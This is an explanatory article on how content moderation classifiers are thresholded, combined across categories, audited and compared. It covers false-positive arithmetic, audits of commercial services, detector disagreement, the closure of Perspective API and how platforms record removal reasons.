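Suppose the chess forum receives the post "Northlanders are all thieves, and you, Sam, had better watch your back." The forum has set a threshold and an action for each category, and its classifier returns these invented scores:

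| Category | Score | Threshold | Flagged | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.91 | 0.80 | Yes | Remove the post |
| Hate with threats | 0.34 | 0.30 | Yes | Urgent human review |
| Harassment | 0.88 | 0.85 | Yes | Hide the post and warn its author |
| Harassment with threats | 0.62 | 0.30 | Yes | Urgent human review |
| Violence | 0.45 | 0.70 | No | Add a content warning |

A forum can set thresholds based on how many posts its moderators can read, as well as how bad each kind of mistake is. If its moderators can read 500 posts a day, it can set the threshold so that about 500 posts a day score above it.

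The simplest way to combine the results is an any-category rule, which treats a post as harmful if it exceeds any category's threshold. The overall "flagged" value in OpenAI's service works this way. The forum can't choose among its three actions from that value alone, so it needs a precedence rule, which ranks the categories by severity and applies the action for the most severe one flagged, in this case urgent review.

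A forum could not decide how to act by choosing the category with the highest score, because a score measures confidence that a category applies, not how serious it is. If nested scores are consistent, hate always scores at least as high as its subcategory, hate with threats, so the forum would never act on the threat.

Precedence makes false alarms in the severe categories more harmful. Suppose 5,000 posts contain ordinary hate and 20 contain hateful threats. The classifier recognises 18 of the threats but also labels 1% of the ordinary hate posts, or 50, as threats. Only about a quarter of the 68 posts in the urgent queue are real threats. If the system banned users automatically, 50 people would receive a harsher penalty than the rules intend.

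*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to use a classifier's score in moderation. A moderator can decide every case with the score as a guide, the system can send only posts near the threshold to a moderator, or a platform with few resources can automate every decision using the threshold. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective API, discourages full automation. Human review doesn't remove all of the classifier's errors, because moderators may trust its scores too much.

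### How false alarms add up

The any-category rule gives a harmless text many chances to trigger a flag. With K categories, each with a false-positive rate *f*, and independent errors, the share of harmless texts flagged is

1 − (1 − *f*)^K

If a forum checks posts against 13 categories, and each category wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless posts independently of the others, the forum will wrongly flag 1 − 0.995¹³, or about 6.3%, of harmless posts. Out of a million harmless posts, that is about 63,000, although no single category wrongly flags more than about 5,000. To bring the total down to 0.5%, the forum would have to reduce each category's rate to about 0.04%.

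Correlated errors lower the total. A chapter of a crime novel might wrongly trigger violence, graphic violence and threatening harassment together, which adds three false flags but only one wrongly flagged text. Whatever the correlation,

share of harmless texts flagged = sum of the false-positive rates ÷ average number of flags per wrongly flagged text

The 13 categories' false positive rates add up to 6.5%. If each wrongly flagged text triggers 2.5 categories on average, the forum flags 2.6% of harmless texts. That share can range from 0.5%, if all 13 categories wrongly flag the same texts, to 6.5%, if no two ever do. If the categories' errors were independent, it would be about 6.3%, close to the maximum.

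Nesting produces some of this correlation. If every false alarm in one of OpenAI's seven subcategories were also a false alarm in its parent, and the six parents' errors were independent, the total would be about 3.0%.

A system that produces fewer false alarms in total can still be unfair. If the false alarms fall mostly on crime novelists, those few users will have their posts flagged constantly while most users never notice the errors.

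Long texts make this problem worse. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, OpenAI suggests splitting long texts into chunks of under 2,000 characters for higher accuracy, but doesn't explain what to do if only some chunks are flagged. If a platform flags the whole text whenever any chunk is flagged, a harmless text with ten chunks requires 130 decisions, 13 per chunk. If each decision has a 0.5% chance of a false flag and errors are independent, the text has a 48% chance of being flagged.

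The any-category rule also helps when a text contains more than one harm. If the classifier detects each of two harms 80% of the time, independently, the rule flags 96% of texts that contain both. But a developer who checks only the overall flag won't notice how often the classifier misses one of the two.

### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues audited OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. They sent over five million queries between March and August 2024, using four public datasets. Because the services have different categories, the researchers chose the scores that best matched each dataset's definition of hate and used the highest one.

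The results depend heavily on the text, as two of the datasets show. Civil Comments contains longer, human-written comments in which the hate is mostly explicit. ToxiGen contains partly machine-generated statements in which the hate is often implicit, such as "Count your spoons after a Northlander visits."

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
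|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a mistake. Half the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the service would have to miss about 54% of them to reach its reported accuracy of 70.3%. The other four services' figures match their reported accuracy.

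Perspective had an advantage on Civil Comments because its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset. Its poor result on ToxiGen is partly due to the threshold used. With an AUROC of 0.83, it usually ranked hateful texts above harmless ones, yet it missed three quarters of the hateful texts. A lower threshold would have caught more. Hartmann and colleagues found similar gaps between ranking and accuracy for other services, and criticise most providers for giving customers little guidance on thresholds.

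The services performed much worse on texts about some groups than they did on average. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful. The researchers also replaced the names of minority groups with those of dominant groups in otherwise identical sentences. They found the same identity-term bias that template tests had shown, with OpenAI's service the least affected.

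Some apparent errors were not the service's fault. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 apparent false alarms and 1,086 apparent misses and recorded explanations for them. Of the explanations for OpenAI's false alarms, 10% were that the text was in fact hateful and 13% were that the researchers couldn't tell. Of the explanations for its misses, 12% were that the text wasn't hateful and 18% were that they couldn't tell. The true error rates may therefore be lower than those in the table.

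The audit ended shortly before OpenAI introduced its current moderation model in September 2024, so the OpenAI figures are for the previous model. The researchers ran the first two experiments twice, about three months apart, and got consistent results.

### A newer test with clear-cut texts

*BELLS-O* gives a much more favourable picture. The researchers, none of whom sells moderation software, tested specialised guards and general language models on 1,400 prompts, 100 for each of 11 harms and 300 harmless ones. People wrote about 30% of the harmful prompts for the benchmark, about 40% came from existing datasets, and a language model generated the rest. A second test used 1,300 pairs of prompts and responses. The table shows three of the leading systems:

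| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% |

The three showed no statistically significant differences in detecting harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b, a general model, so speed was the clearer reason to choose a specialised guard.

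These systems are newer than those in the 2024 audit, but the test was also easier because it included only texts that were unambiguously harmful or harmless. That would have excluded most of the audit's hard cases, such as implied insults and reclaimed slurs. Measuring how much of the improvement comes from better models would require running the same systems on both sets of texts.

If a system raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, its measured false-positive rate is 0.0%, but the true rate for such prompts could still be as high as about 1%. The researchers repeated the test five times, which shows how stable the answers are but doesn't add new texts.

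The researchers also found a bias in their own data. A Mistral-based model had generated some of the prompts, and in an early run Ministral, a small Mistral model, scored a suspiciously high 97%. After another model paraphrased the generated prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

### When two detectors read the same conversations

Running two detectors on the same conversations shows how much the measured rate of harm depends on the detector, and it requires no labels. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, used OpenAI's service and Detoxify, an open toxicity detection model. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compared a moderation service's harassment flags with matches to a list of abusive and coercive phrases, on 1.5 million user messages.

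| | *WildChat* | Mistreatment study |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the moderation service | 6.05% | 1.10% |
| Flagged by the other detector | 8.12% | 2.12% |
| Flagged by both | 3.73% | 0.22% |
| Share of all flagged messages that both flagged | 36% | 7% |

Different thresholds explain part of the disagreement. *WildChat* counted any Detoxify score above 0.1 as toxic, and Detoxify flagged more messages overall than OpenAI's service did. The overlap therefore could not have exceeded 75%, even if Detoxify had flagged every message that OpenAI's service flagged. The detectors also detect different kinds of content. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's service flagged, whereas Detoxify is a toxicity model.

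In the mistreatment study, 35% of the messages that both detectors flagged were hostile towards the chatbot, compared with 8.1% for the moderation service alone. A platform could have moderators read the messages flagged by both detectors first. Requiring both flags would be a poor way to find all the harassment, since it discards 80% of the moderation service's harassment flags. To estimate how common mistreatment is, the study recommends counting messages that either detector flags, although many of those flags will be wrong.

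The choice of detector can change a conclusion. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used Detoxify and OpenAI's service to score publicly shared conversations from five chatbots. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user messages and 1.6% of chatbot responses, so users seemed more toxic than chatbots. OpenAI's service flagged 2.9% of user messages and 3.2% of responses, which suggests that they were about equal. The detectors also disagreed about which chatbot was most toxic. Detoxify flagged Claude's responses most often (6.4%), while OpenAI's service flagged 6.3% of Grok's responses, the highest rate, and 3.1% of Claude's. Claude's figures come from only 946 conversations.

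Moderation systems can disagree mostly because one has a category that the others lack. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three systems on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions. OpenAI's service flagged 2%, Google's ShieldGemma 1% and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for specialised advice, a category that the other two don't have. Giving advice is an ordinary part of counselling, so Llama Guard's taxonomy was a poor fit for these texts.

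The extra flags did not help much in finding bad counselling. Measured against Kim and colleagues' labels of harmful therapist responses, Llama Guard had a recall of 34% and a balanced accuracy of 51%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless responses correctly passed, so Llama Guard must also have flagged about 32% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's recall was 9% and ShieldGemma's was 3%. These figures are low partly because a dismissive or unprofessional remark can be bad therapy without fitting any of the systems' categories.

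Kim and colleagues ran each system five times on every transcript. The few results that changed usually gained or lost a secondary category, while the overall verdict stayed the same. A platform that acts only on the overall verdict would be unaffected, but one that sets penalties by category precedence could penalize the same text differently on different runs.

### The closure of Perspective API

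Comparisons over time also require the detector to stay the same. Perspective API, which researchers have used to measure toxicity since 2017, closes on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Some papers tested it, but many used it as a measuring instrument, for example to compare political discussions, filter language models' training data or grade their output. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without version numbers or a public list of changes, so the same text could receive a different score later.

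In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public toxicity benchmark. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older published one could therefore have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in safety.

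Retraining was reasonable because slurs and coded language change, but researchers needed the older versions to remain available, or at least a record of when the model changed. A platform can detect unannounced changes by rescoring a fixed set of texts every month. If "Northlanders are all thieves" scored 0.84 in May and 0.71 in June, a threshold of 0.8 no longer catches it, and removals can fall even if users post as much abuse as before.

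Other properties of the scores caused misunderstandings. Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 on ordinary traffic doesn't mean a 70% chance of toxicity. The service also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation omitted, so a long post with a threat in its last sentence could have received a low score.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new detector with Perspective on those texts, but not on new ones. Hartmann and colleagues think that replacing Perspective with OpenAI's free service would create the same dependence, because OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest". They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about its system than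 its competitors did about theirs.

### Measuring precision on live traffic

OpenAI recently estimated the precision of an image classifier on live traffic. Its model card for the classifier, which detects child sexual abuse images, was published in November and reports separate offline and online evaluations (OpenAI, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarises the results on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and that its flags were about twice as likely to be right.

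Those results are the same finding. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total number of flags falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52 = 1.9. The factor doesn't determine the precision itself, which could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 77%.

The comparison also shows how an operator can learn something about recall without knowing how much harm it misses. If a system flags *N* items with precision *P*, and the traffic contains *H* harmful items, its recall is *N* × *P* ÷ *H*. When two systems run on the same traffic, *H* cancels out:

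recall of new system ÷ recall of old system = (*N* × *P* for the new system) ÷ (*N* × *P* for the old system)

For OpenAI's classifiers, the ratio is about 1, so the new tool misses about as much as the old one. The ratio would be the same whether both tools found 95% of abusive images or 30%.

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that processed 30 days of image advertisements, 400 million in total, under a policy on sexual content. The system first selected images that resembled known violations or came from accounts with earlier ones, then removed duplicates. A large language model reviewed the roughly 400,000 that remained, and the system copied its labels to nearly identical images.

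The system labelled about twice as many images as an older model, with higher precision, so its recall must have been at least twice as high. It helped prevent more than 15% of user views of violating image advertisements. However, a new kind of violation from an account with a clean record might never reach the language model.

Measuring absolute recall requires a set of known harmful examples, and results on such a set can reveal problems that don't show up in average precision. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal of OpenAI's image classifier detected about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85–90% for the other racial groups reported. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and ask it to investigate the cause. Other developers of such classifiers don't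 publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their tools do better.

An auditor can send texts to a commercial moderation service and record its scores, but can't see how often each harm occurs on a customer's platform, how much harm the platform misses or which thresholds it uses. Two platforms could buy the same service and make very different decisions. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms. Hartmann and colleagues noted in 2025 that this right doesn't extend to Jigsaw, even though it is a subsidiary of Google.

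### What a single recorded reason hides

The records that platforms keep can also hide co-occurring harms. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, of which 500 contain only harassment, 200 contain only hate and 300 contain both. The totals it publishes depend on how it records the 300:

| How the platform records reasons | Harassment | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Every reason that applies | 800 | 500 |
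| One reason, with hate taking precedence | 500 | 500 |
| One reason, with harassment taking precedence | 800 | 200 |

The posts are the same in each row, but the count for hate varies from 200 to 500. If the platform changed its precedence rule in June, its count of hate removals would change suddenly even if its users behaved as before. Comparing platforms is harder still, because each may choose its main reason differently. This matters for the EU's database of moderation decisions, which combines reports from many companies. With only one reason per decision, researchers can't identify the 300 posts that contained both harms or learn how often harms occur together on real platforms.

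Recording only one reason for removing a post can also lead to wrong decisions on appeal. If the record for the post about Northlanders and Sam mentions only hate, and a reviewer decides that the first half was a quotation, the platform might restore the post without considering the threat to Sam. If the platform later trains a classifier on its records, the post becomes an example of text without harassment, and the classifier learns to miss harassment.
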